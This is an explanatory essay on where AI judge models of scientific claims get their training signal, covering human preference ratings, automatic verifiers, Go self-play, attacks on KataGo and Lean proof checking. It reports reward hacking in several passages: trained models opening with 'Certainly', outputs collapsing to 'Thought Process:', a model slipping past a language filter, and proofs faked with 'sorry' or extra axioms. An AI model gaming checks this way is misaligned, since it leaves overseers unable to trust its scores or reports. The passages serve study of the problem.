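# Sources of Training Signal for AI Systems That Judge Scientific Claims

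## What it takes to teach a machine to judge a scientific claim

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, produce text by predicting the next likely word. Researchers also use them to assess science by grading proofs, refereeing papers, ranking ideas for experiments or forecasting experimental results. A model in that role is a judge model. It needs a training signal, which is information during training about which of its outputs were better or worse. A Go program gets this signal easily, because it can play against itself and the rules determine who won. Most scientific claims have no known correct answer to train on. Developers instead use people's ratings, automatic checks where they exist, or the written record of past science (historical text, for short), and the judge model tends to inherit the faults of whatever it learned from.

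"Judge" can mean several tasks, and a hypothetical claim helps separate them. Suppose a laboratory reports that a drug slows a Parkinson's-like disease in mice. It gave the drug to twelve mice and left twelve untreated, and after eight weeks the treated mice stayed longer on a rotating rod, a test of balance and movement.

Someone might ask whether the claim is correct, meaning that the drug slows the disease in mice, or whether the result will replicate, meaning that a second laboratory following the same steps would see the same difference. The answers can differ. If the drug is a mild stimulant, the result may replicate even though the claim is false, because treated mice cling to the rod for longer in every laboratory while the disease progresses as fast as before. If the drug works but its effect is modest, a repeat with twelve mice per group may miss it by chance.

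If the laboratory next proposes a study in older mice with advanced disease, judging whether that study will work means forecasting the result of an experiment nobody has run. A true claim about young mice does not settle that forecast. The importance of the finding is a separate question. The drug could work, the result could replicate, and the next study could succeed, but the finding could still matter little because an older, cheaper drug does the same job.

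Repeating an experiment can provide evidence within months of whether its result replicates, and the next study will report its own result. No single measurement settles whether a claim is correct. A finding's importance becomes clear, if at all, from what people do with it over years, so people use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one they want. The usual proxy for importance is citations, which are poor evidence of whether the finding is correct.

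### Text, ratings and checks

Text is the most plentiful source. In pretraining, a language model goes through an enormous body of writing and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives the objective as minimizing the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual text. This quantity is a penalty for poor predictions. For example, if "the drug slowed the disease in" is followed by "mice", the penalty is 0.69 if the model gave "mice" a probability of one half, and 4.6 if it gave one in a hundred. Training repeatedly adjusts the model to lower the penalty.

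That penalty measures how well the model predicts what people wrote about mice, so a false sentence earns the same credit as a true one if the model predicts it equally well. The signal is still useful for training a judge, because a model can better predict a results section from a methods section if it has some grasp of how experiments turn out, and because the record includes retractions, failed replications and hostile reviews. But the record also contains the errors of its day. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) note that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted a luminiferous aether, a medium supposed to carry light, without supporting evidence. Later experiments and theory corrected them. Bowkis and colleagues add that such correction works well where hypotheses are easy to test, as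 in physics, and less well in fields like psychology. The record should therefore be better training data in some fields than in others.

Human ratings supply a more pointed signal. Developers show people two outputs for the same request and ask which is better, since, as Liu and colleagues note, comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one. They then fit a reward model, a model that predicts such preferences. The usual construction takes a pretrained language model, removes the final layer that produces words, and puts in its place one that produces a single number, the score $r$. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, ties scores to choices:

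$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Suppose assessment A of the mouse study warns that twelve animals per group is a small sample, while assessment B calls the result convincing. If the reward model scores A at 2 and B at 1, the formula predicts that raters will choose A 73% of the time. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same 73%, because the formula uses only the difference between the scores. Fitting the model means adjusting the scores until the predicted percentages match the raters' actual choices. A higher score therefore means that raters would tend to prefer that output to the other, but the comparison doesn't show whether either output is good.

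The formula also assumes that all raters use the same standard. In practice they differ in expertise, attention and values, and Liu and colleagues warn that ignoring those differences can bias the fitted scores. A neurologist and an annotator without medical training could easily rank A and B differently. Once developers have the reward model, they use it to train another model (or the next version of the same one) to produce outputs that score high, usually with a penalty for drifting far from where it started. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

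When a program can check the answer, developers can train a model without human raters. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) takes its reward from an automatic check, typically a rule-based verifier such as a proof checker or a suite of software tests. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, traces the name to a training recipe called Tülu 3 and the method's popularity to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), a program checked mathematics by comparing the final answer with the known one, and checked code by running it against prepared test cases. Training with only these rewards and an equally weighted one for layout raised the score of a preliminary version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition.

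The algorithm behind that run is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced as a cheaper variant of an older method. The older method trains a second large model to estimate how well an answer ought to score, so that the training can tell a pleasant surprise from an expected success. GRPO replaces that second model with a simple comparison. The language model answers the same question several times, and each answer's reward $r_i$ becomes an advantage $A_i$, its standing relative to the group:

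$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $s$ is their standard deviation, which measures how spread out they are. If only the first of four answers is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0 and their mean is 0.25. The standard deviation is about 0.43 when calculated by dividing by the number of answers, as in *Dr. MAS* (2026). The right answer gets (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.43, or about −0.58. Training then makes the words of the first answer more probable and those of the other three less probable, in proportion to these values. If three answers are right and one is wrong, each right answer gets about 0.58 and the wrong one gets about −1.73.

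If all four answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, so a check that no answer passes is as useless as one that every answer passes. The formula also does not depend on where the rewards came from, so if the checker gives its single 1 to a wrong answer, that answer receives the advantage of 1.73. Shao and colleagues used GRPO with a learned reward model, sampling 64 answers per question, and raised their model's score on a standard set of competition problems from 46.8% to 51.7%. DeepSeek-R1 used 16 answers and fixed rules.

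RLVR covers only claims that a program can check. A program can compare two numbers, but it cannot score the claim "the drug slows the disease" as 1 or 0 without somebody running an experiment.

### Random and systematic error

All these signals contain mistakes, but the error rate is a poor predictor of harm because it doesn't show whether the mistakes are independent. Suppose raters pick the worse of two assessments 30% of the time, for unrelated reasons such as tiredness or misreading a graph. The majority of 101 such raters will almost certainly be right. If 70% of raters instead share a weakness for confident prose, the majority of 101 will almost certainly be wrong when a confident bad assessment is paired with a hesitant good one, and asking ten thousand only makes the wrong answer look more certain. A model can learn the truth from raters with independent errors if it has enough data,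 whereas more data from raters with a shared bias makes it more likely to equate confidence with quality.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, make the same distinction for automatic checks. A verifier's errors are random if the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is correct. They are systematic if it also depends on the question or the answer's content, as when the verifier passes anything that contains a certain word. To compare the effects of the two kinds, they took arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which can be checked perfectly, and added known errors to the checker. They then trained two small language models against it with a close relative of GRPO.

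Randomly flipping the reward mostly delayed learning. Checkers that also accepted any answer containing a particular word did more harm. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracy of 85.6% with the clean checker, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python". Models learned to open with "Certainly", and their accuracy stalled, but the word can precede a correct calculation. "Python" came with imitation computer code followed by an arbitrary number, so the checker was rewarding guesses.

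A low initial error rate did not ensure that a checker would train a good model. Egashira and colleagues compared a checker that accepted wrong answers within a margin on either side of the true value with one that accepted them on only one side. The second made strictly fewer mistakes at the start but produced the worse model, apparently because it pushed all the answers in the same direction. By contrast, a checker that rejected every correct answer written in English, which at first was nearly all of them, only slowed training. One of the models learned to do its sums in Chinese, and the other got past the language detector by inserting repetitive English words. Wrong acceptances seem to be more dangerous than wrong rejections because a model can learn to produce more of them.

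These experiments used small models, simple arithmetic and errors that the experimenters introduced deliberately, and random error is not always so harmless. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped at random, while another model was barely affected at 40%. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, add that noise in practice is often systematic and ambiguous. They also regard faults in the checking program as often fixable engineering issues, which is plausible for school mathematics but less so for other subjects. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers recognise on average 86 to 93% of correct answers in mathematics but only 35 to 58% on general-science questions. Rejecting correct answers is the milder kind of error, but these figures show how quickly a rule that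 works for numbers becomes less reliable when answers are in ordinary words.

Human raters may normally make systematic errors on the questions that matter most. Bowkis and colleagues call the hardest cases "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", meaning tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Identifying a bus in a photograph is fuzzy because nobody can write down the rule, but people get it right. Judging whether a line of research deserves ten years of work is also fuzzy, and people have a bad record at it. Adding more raters does not help if they err in the same direction.

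### Why optimisation finds the errors

A judge model's error rate stays the same on a fixed set of papers, but it changes when people use the model's scores to pick the highest-scoring of many outputs or to train a model to score highly. Each score is the output's true worth plus some error, so a search for the highest score finds outputs with large errors in their favour as well as outputs with high worth.

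*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) works out the mildest case, in which the scoring error is pure noise and both true quality and noise follow a bell curve. The share of any scoring advantage that reflects true quality is, on average, the variance of quality divided by the combined variance of quality and noise. If the two variances are equal, an output that scores 2 points above average is on average 1 point better. Selecting for high scores then rewards luck as well as quality, but harder selection still produces better outputs.

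Their experiments turned out less kindly. Since human labels cost too much for measurements on this scale, they let a large reward model play the part of the human raters, had it label 100,000 comparisons, and fitted smaller reward models to those labels. Then they optimised against the small models and watched the large one's score. It rose, reached a peak, and fell, while the small models' scores kept climbing. For the method of generating $n$ answers and keeping the best, a simple curve fitted:

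$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $d$ measures how far the selected answers have moved from what the model would ordinarily write, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The true gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and past twice that distance the answers are worse than with no selection at all. Mild noise cannot produce a fall, so the small reward models must have had a different kind of error, which the search found. Even labels with only random mistakes can cause such errors, because a reward model trained on a finite number of comparisons learns some of the chance patterns in them as fixed preferences.

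More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of either the amount of optimisation or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Setting constants aside, if a thousand comparisons are what limits the gain, doubling it would take a trillion. The law fitted well in a modern repeat of the older experiment, with up to 300,000 comparisons, and it kept its form when the labels were noisy. But both experiments use a model in place of human raters and treat its verdicts as correct. They measure how far a reward model departs from its raters' judgments, and any systematic error in those judgments would add to that.

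Reward hacking means scoring well on the training signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model judge that could pass answers because of a stock opening phrase. When other researchers trained a model against this judge, 94% of the model's outputs became just the words "Thought Process:". DeepSeek-AI did not use learned reward models for its reasoning tasks because it had seen them hacked in large training runs. For general tasks like writing, where it had no check to use instead, it used preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

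In science, the result would more likely be a persuasive paper than an empty one. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training a model on human approval removes the errors reviewers catch, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. Nobody seems to have measured this for research papers, but it follows from the same reasoning as the curve above.

Occasional use of a perfect checker can help a good deal. When Egashira and colleagues brought it back for one training step in ten, the models that had stalled mostly recovered. The collapsing "python" run needed it every other step. For the mouse study, the perfect checker would be something like a careful repeat of the experiment, and even one repeat for every ten verdicts would take a lot of laboratory work.

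### When true claims are rare

Even a judge model whose errors are modest and purely random can mislead if most of the claims it evaluates are false. If 100 of 1,000 claims are true, and the model accepts 90% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, it will accept 90 true claims and 90 false ones, so half of the claims it accepts will be false.

A judge that classifies 90% of true claims and 90% of false claims correctly has an overall accuracy of 90%, but if only 100 of 1,000 claims are true, a judge that rejects everything is equally accurate. The first judge would accept 90 true claims and 90 false ones, so only half of its acceptances would be correct. That proportion depends heavily on how many of the claims are true. If 500 were true, the same judge would accept 450 true claims and 50 false ones, and 90% of its acceptances would be correct. If only 10 were true, it would accept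 9 true claims and 99 false ones. Accuracy on a balanced set of true and false claims is therefore a poor guide to how a judge will do on, say, a thousand speculative drug candidates. When 100 of the 1,000 claims are true, reducing false acceptances helps more than catching the remaining true claims. A judge that caught every true claim would still accept 90 false ones alongside the 100 true, whereas one that accepted 1% of false claims instead of 10% would accept 9 false ones alongside 90 true.

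This judge is poor at selecting true claims, but it might still work as a teacher. If its errors are random, a true claim earns the reward nine times as often as a false one, and training pushes in the right direction, only more slowly than with a perfect judge (the mathematics of faulty verifiers makes this exact). But if the 90 false claims it accepts share a feature, such as a tidy story based on too few mice, a model that writes claims can learn to add that feature, and the judge will then accept more than 10% of false claims. In the experiment with the two-sided margin, the checker was accepting nearly every wrong answer by about the fiftieth step.

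### What to ask of a signal

An accuracy figure alone does not show whether a signal is fit to train a judge. It also matters what the signal measures, and which of the four questions that answers. Raters who compare two summaries of the mouse study show which summary they prefer, while a repeat of the study shows whether the rod result comes back. The signal must also cover the claims being judged, and a proof checker cannot check claims about mice. Delay matters too. A test suite gives results in seconds and a repeat of the mouse study in months, while a finding's standing among neurologists may take decades to settle, by which time the model being trained will be long out of use. Cost determines how many verdicts there are to learn from, and whether anyone can afford an occasional true check on a cheap signal. Finally, the signal has to survive optimisation, which means it must still track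 what it measured after a model has been trained for a few thousand steps to score well on it.

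## Go and chess: learning from the rules of the game

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The rules settle the result of a finished game, so a Go program has a training signal without errors. Judging who is winning halfway through a game is much harder. A typical position allows about 250 moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can work through every continuation. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, notes that no scientist found successful rules of thumb for Go, which left programs to learn from records of games or by playing against themselves.

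### From human games to self-play

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program first trained on human games. The team trained a policy network, which gives every legal move a probability, on 30 million positions from an online Go server. In positions it had not seen, its first choice matched the human player's move 57.0% of the time, against 44.4% for the best earlier program. The team then had a copy of the network play earlier versions of itself and adjusted it to make winning moves more likely. The copy beat the original in more than 80% of games, although the only new information it received was who won each game.

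AlphaGo judges positions with a second network, the value network, which estimates who will win, perhaps a hundred moves before the rules determine the winner. Silver and colleagues first trained it on the human games, but successive positions in a game differ by a single stone and share one result, so the network memorised results. Its squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on other games. They then had the program play itself 30 million times and took one position from each game, which brought the two errors to 0.226 and 0.234. A single evaluation by this network was nearly as accurate as playing the position out repeatedly with the stronger policy network, and took 15,000 times less computation.

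AlphaGo's search worked better with move suggestions from the policy network trained to imitate people than with those from the stronger self-taught network, presumably because people consider a wider range of promising moves. However, the self-taught network's games were better training material for judging positions. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0, and a later version beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

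### The loop in AlphaGo Zero

The next program, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. Silver and Hassabis (2017) explained in DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaGo Zero*, that for some problems human knowledge may be too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable. The technical paper, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a single network that takes a position and returns move probabilities $p$ and a value $v$, which runs from −1 (the player to move is certain to lose) to +1 (certain to win). A value of 0.6 corresponds to an 80% chance of winning. The network's parameters are random at the start, so both outputs are worthless until it is trained.

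Before each move the program searches. It runs 1,600 simulations, each of which follows a line of possible moves from the current position. At every step the simulation takes the move with the highest $Q + U$, where $Q$ is the average value found so far after that move and $U$ is a bonus for moves the search has neglected:

$$U = c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{total}}}}{1+N}$$

Here $P$ is the probability the network gave the move, $N$ is the number of simulations that have tried it, $N_{\text{total}}$ is the number that have tried any move from that position, and $c$ is a constant. With $c$ set to 1 for illustration, a move with $P = 0.4$ that none of the first 100 simulations tried has a bonus of 4. No average value can exceed 1, so the search soon tries it. After nine tries the bonus would be only 0.4, and whether the search keeps trying the move depends mainly on its average value. When a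 simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the averages of all the moves that led there. The share of simulations that went to each move gives a new set of probabilities, $\pi$, which is usually much better than the network's first guess, $p$, because the search looks ahead.

The program chooses moves for both sides in this way until the game ends. The rules then give the result $z$, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. Training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce a penalty over the recorded positions:

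$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi \cdot \log p + c'\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term trains the judge. If the network gave a player a value of 0.6 and that player lost, the penalty is (−1 − 0.6)², or 2.56. If the player won, the penalty is only 0.16. The second term is the penalty from language-model pretraining, with the search's choices in place of the next word. It teaches the network to suggest immediately what the search took 1,600 simulations to find. The last term discourages large parameters. The improved network then guides the next round of searches, which produce stronger games to learn from.

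Every position in a game gets the same $z$, even if the loser was ahead until a late blunder. These labeling errors are mostly random and average out over millions of games. But the average is the chance of winning when both sides play like the current program, which can differ from the result of perfect play.

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017; journal version 2018) extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) in a program called AlphaZero. AlphaZero needed only the rules of each game and the results of its games, with draws scored as 0. In a 100-game chess match, it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none against Stockfish, a champion program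 that evaluated positions using human-designed features such as material and king safety. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second while Stockfish examined 70 million, so its better judgement made up for searching nearly 900 times fewer positions.

### What imitation misses

To compare self-play with human teaching, AlphaGo Zero's developers trained a second network of the same design on human games and tested both networks on games between professionals. The table shows the share of professional moves each network predicted and its squared error in predicting the winner. Always giving both players a 50% chance would produce an error of 0.25.

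| Training | Moves predicted | Error on winners |
|---|---|---|
| Human games | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-play, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-play, larger network, 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The human-trained network matched professionals' moves more often, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train. According to the text of the authors' manuscript, the human-trained network also predicted winners better, but the manuscript's table, which is the source used here, shows the reverse. Comparing the networks' errors in predicting winners is somewhat unfair to the human-trained network, because it learned from amateur games and its training gave game results only a hundredth of their usual weight to stop it memorising them.

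Ranking these networks by their agreement with experts would have put the weaker player first. Agreement is a good guide at lower levels of play. In the original AlphaGo, Silver and colleagues found that small gains in predicting human moves led to large gains in playing strength. But once a program plays about as well as the experts, a disagreement may be the expert's mistake, and in Go the result of the game can show who was wrong. When a judge model disagrees with a referee about a paper, there may be no such result to check, and a test that scores the model by agreement will mark it down even if it is right.

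Learning from human examples did not stop a program from becoming superhuman if it then trained on a better signal. AlphaGo Master, which began with human games and continued with self-play, beat top professionals 60–0 online. It lost to AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11, but Zero was larger and Master used features designed by people, so that match doesn't isolate the effect of starting with human games.

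### The conditions, tried on a mouse study

Self-play works in Go because the rules are complete, a program can play unlimited games with little compute per game, each game has a definite result, and that result is itself the goal. The hypothetical study of 24 mice on a rotating rod doesn't fully meet any of these conditions.

AlphaGo Zero's search uses the rules of Go to compute exactly which position follows each move, but no program can compute the state of a mouse eight weeks after its first dose of a drug. Researchers could train a model to predict it, but a search for good drugs would then also find drugs that the model wrongly predicts will work, just as a search using a learned reward model also finds outputs that the model scores too highly.

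AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, or about 19 a second. Running as many mouse studies, with 24 mice in each, would take almost 118 million mice, which is impractical. A program can also return to a position and try another move, but a laboratory can't both give a mouse a drug and withhold it over the same eight weeks. It has to compare groups of mice, and the groups may differ by chance.

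Even Go needed precise rules to give every game a definite result. Human scoring methods are not well defined if play stops before the borders between territories are settled, so AlphaGo Zero trained under the Tromp–Taylor rules, which a computer can apply to any final position, with a limit of 722 moves per game. Biologists can similarly get a yes or a no by fixing in advance how much longer treated mice must stay on the rod, though with so few mice a no may be due to chance.

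More money would not meet the last condition, because time on the rod is only a proxy for slower disease, whereas winning is a Go program's actual goal. A fully automated laboratory that ran the test a million times would train a judge that is excellent at predicting rod times but not necessarily at predicting the course of the disease. Mathematics comes closer to meeting all four conditions, and DeepMind's AlphaProof applies the method to it.

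### How superhuman programs lose

A Go program trained by self-play can be stronger than any human and still lose to a much weaker opponent that exploits its weaknesses. For several years self-play had also seemed to make such programs hard to trick, since each always trained against an opponent of its own strength. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available program, which learns by a version of AlphaZero's method. They trained an attacking program on games against a fixed copy of KataGo and let it use KataGo's network to predict the replies. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting much stronger than the best human players. Human amateurs could still beat the attacker, which was trained with about 14% as much computation as KataGo.

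The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo's value network typically puts KataGo's chance of winning above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. More search helps, but KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games with ten million simulations per move, which can take over an hour on good home hardware. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the attack from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online without computer help.

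Another attacker exploited a difference between the formal rules and the way people play. Against KataGo with its search switched off, it won 99.9% of games by getting KataGo to pass too early. KataGo had surrounded a large area containing a few stray enemy stones, which human players would normally agree were dead. Tromp–Taylor scoring gives no points for such an area until the stones are captured. KataGo had trained under this rule, and banning early passing was enough to stop the attack.

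The rings were much harder to deal with. In December 2022 KataGo's developer began starting a small share of its self-play games, 0.08% at first, from ring positions. The original attacker then won no games in one 50-game test, but after further training it won 47% of games against the repaired program. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later versions in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. A new attacker using a larger, longer ring won 56% of games against the May 2024 network, even with 65,536 simulations per move.

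Tseng and colleagues also ran nine rounds in which the defender trained against the latest attacker and the attacker then trained against the improved defender. The final defender reliably beat the earlier attackers, but the last attacker won 42% of games against it at that same high search setting. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the defender, won 81% of games at 512 simulations per move but only 4% at 4,096. In a third attempt, they replaced KataGo's type of network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The transformer lost 78% of games to a retrained attacker.

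These repairs increased the computation needed to attack the program but did not make it safe. Training against a known attack takes little computation, and Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. However, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. Nearly all the successful attacks were variations on the ring, with differences that barely matter to a person. The network seems to learn the particular rings it trains on without learning what they have in common.

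Since changing the type of network did not help, Tseng and colleagues regard self-play as a likely cause. If both sides misjudge rings in the same way, neither will exploit the mistake, and few training games will expose it. The rules would have scored those games correctly, so this failure differs from that of faulty checkers, which reward wrong answers. Even a perfect verifier trains a judge only on the positions that come up in training, and an opponent trying to win can steer the game towards positions that did not.

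A model trained to write scientific claims that a judge scores highly would likewise be rewarded for finding cases the judge had not learned to handle. KataGo's developer could generate as many new ring positions as he liked and score the resulting games by the rules, but someone would have to run more mouse studies to correct a judge's errors about mouse studies.

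## Mathematics: proofs checked by computer

For most of history, the only way to check that each step of a mathematical proof followed from earlier ones was for another mathematician to read it. Programs called proof checkers can now do this. Someone writes the theorem and its proof as code, and the checker accepts the code only if every step obeys fixed rules of logic. Most recent AI work on mathematics uses Lean, a programming language designed for this purpose, as its checker.

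### What Lean checks

A complete theorem in Lean can fit on one line:

`theorem add_nothing (n : ℕ) : n + 0 = n := rfl`

The opening names the theorem and introduces n, which can be any natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on). The statement, n + 0 = n, comes next. The proof, after `:=`, is the single word `rfl`, short for reflexivity. It works when both sides are the same once Lean has unfolded the definitions. Lean defines addition by two rules, n + 0 = n and n + (m + 1) = (n + m) + 1. The first rule turns the left side into the right side, so Lean accepts the proof.

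The statement 0 + n = n is also true, but Lean rejects `rfl` as a proof of it, because neither rule applies until the n to the right of the plus sign is known to be 0 or m + 1 for some m. The proof needs induction. The first rule gives 0 + 0 = 0, and if 0 + n = n, the second rule gives 0 + (n + 1) = (0 + n) + 1 = n + 1, so the statement holds for every n. A rejection therefore shows that a proof is inadequate, but the statement may still be true. An accepted proof covers every natural number, which testing examples cannot do.

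Longer proofs use tactics, commands that replace the current goal with easier ones until nothing remains to prove. OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems*, which describes an early AI prover, includes a school competition problem: if x is less than 2 and |x − 2| = p, show that x − p = 2 − 2p. The prover first proves that |x − 2| equals −(x − 2), then substitutes p for |x − 2|, and finishes the algebra with a tactic for linear equations.

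Each tactic must produce a full proof in Lean's basic language, and a comparatively small program called the kernel checks that proof, so nobody has to trust the tactics or the language model that chose them. A false theorem could pass only if the kernel had a bug or the axioms (Lean's starting assumptions) contradicted one another. Mathematicians have worked from closely related axioms for about a century without finding a contradiction.

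An author can cheat by typing `sorry` in place of a proof, which Lean allows with a warning, or by adding the desired conclusion as a new axiom. A program can detect both tricks because Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on. If a proof uses neither, Lean's acceptance is near-certain evidence that the formal statement follows from the axioms. Wrong acceptances did the most damage in the experiments with faulty arithmetic checkers, and Lean makes almost none.

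### AlphaProof

Lean meets most of the conditions that made self-play work in Go. A program can compute exactly what remains to prove after each tactic, go back and try another, and repeat this millions of times. Lean either accepts a proof or rejects it, and a valid proof is the goal itself. But while every Go game starts from the same empty board and ends with a winner, a prover needs a large supply of statements to practise on, and an untrained prover that fails to prove any of them learns nothing. OpenAI's early prover addressed this by using statements of varying difficulty that people had collected by hand. It proved the easy ones, trained on those proofs, and tried again. After eight rounds it solved 41.2% of miniF2F, a set of olympiad-style problems, compared with a previous best of 29.3%.

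Google DeepMind's AlphaProof applies AlphaZero's method to Lean. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes the method. The first step is formalisation, the machine translation of problems from ordinary language into Lean statements. According to a summary of the paper by the education site DAIR.AI, a system based on Google's Gemini model turned about 1 million problems into about 80 million formal statements. It succeeded on the first attempt 60% of the time.

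A mistranslation does little harm at this stage. If the original problem was to show that a quantity is at least 3, and the translation says "at least 4", the translation is still a precise statement that AlphaProof can practise on, and Lean will still correctly check whether any proof of it is valid. If the altered statement is false, AlphaProof can learn by disproving it.

The second step is the search, which works like AlphaZero's, with what remains to be proved in place of the board position and tactics in place of moves. Unlike a move in Go, a tactic can split a goal into several cases, and that line of proof fails if any one of them can't be proved.

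In the third step, AlphaProof learns from whether Lean accepts a proof, much as AlphaZero learns from the result of a game. Its network becomes more likely to suggest the tactics that led to accepted proofs. For a very hard problem, AlphaProof does some of this training while trying to solve it. It generates many variants of the problem and learns from those, as Particle.news' *Nature Publishes AlphaProof, DeepMind’s Verifiable Math AI Behind IMO Silver-Level Score* explains.

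AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, in the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for secondary-school students. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate program for geometry, solved a fourth, giving Google DeepMind (2024) a score equivalent to a silver medal. This was the first time an AI system had reached medal level. Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that the computation took several days, while contestants get nine hours. People also translated the contest problems into Lean by hand, so the medal is evidence only about finding proofs, not about formalisation.

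### Proving the wrong statement

Mistranslation matters a great deal more to someone who wants to know whether a particular claim is true. Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, and it resisted mathematicians for more than 250 years. For an even number n greater than 2, a faithful translation of the conclusion is:

`∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p + q = n`

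This states that there exist natural numbers p and q such that p is prime, q is prime, and they add up to n. Now suppose that a translator replaces the last "and" (∧) with "implies" (→):

`∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime → p + q = n`

The new version only requires two numbers that add up to n *if* both are prime. Choosing zero for both satisfies this for every n, because zero is not prime and the condition never applies. Lean correctly accepts a one-line proof along these lines, since the formal statement is true. But the statement has nothing to do with Goldbach's conjecture, and a reader who looked only at the theorem's name and the checker's approval would not find that out.

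Definitions can go wrong in the same way. Lean gives every calculation a value, so in the natural numbers 2 − 3 and 1 ÷ 0 are both 0. A translator who forgets this can make a true statement false or a hard one easy. If a definition is so strict that no object satisfies it, every theorem about those objects is trivially true. Definitions in research mathematics also build on other definitions. Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, reports that a start-up's AI agents translated the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry, from about 7,654 pages into about 16 million lines of Lean, or around 2,100 lines per page. A person checking one theorem can skip the proofs but still has to read the statement and every definition it depends on.

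Few published measurements show how often formalisations go wrong. AlphaProof's 60% implies that 40% of first attempts fail, but that figure covers every kind of failure and doesn't show how many produce a trivially true statement. Even a few of those would matter, because a prover solves the easy statements first. Suppose someone translates 1,000 unsolved problems and gets 400 wrong. If one in ten of the faulty statements is easy, and the prover can solve one in a hundred of the genuine ones (both rates are invented), Lean will accept 40 proofs of the wrong statement and 6 of the right one, so about 87% of the apparent solutions would be proofs of mistranslated problems.

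One recent dispute is about whether a correctly checked theorem was the one people wanted. In October 2026 OpenAI claimed a proof that pure Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework behind particle physics, exists. Proving this is part of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which carry a million dollars each. In a blog post, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, the Columbia mathematician Peter Woit argues that the Lean code establishes existence only in a weak sense, which the official description of the prize problem explicitly excludes unless it comes with further properties. Woit is a fierce critic of the announcement, while the physicists OpenAI asked to assess the work have been more favourable. Running Lean again would not settle the disagreement, because both sides can accept every line of the code and still differ over what the theorem is worth.

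A proof checker doesn't measure how important a theorem is. Lean returns the same result for a valid proof of n + 0 = n as it would for a valid solution to a Millennium Prize problem.

### A checked theorem and an unchecked paper

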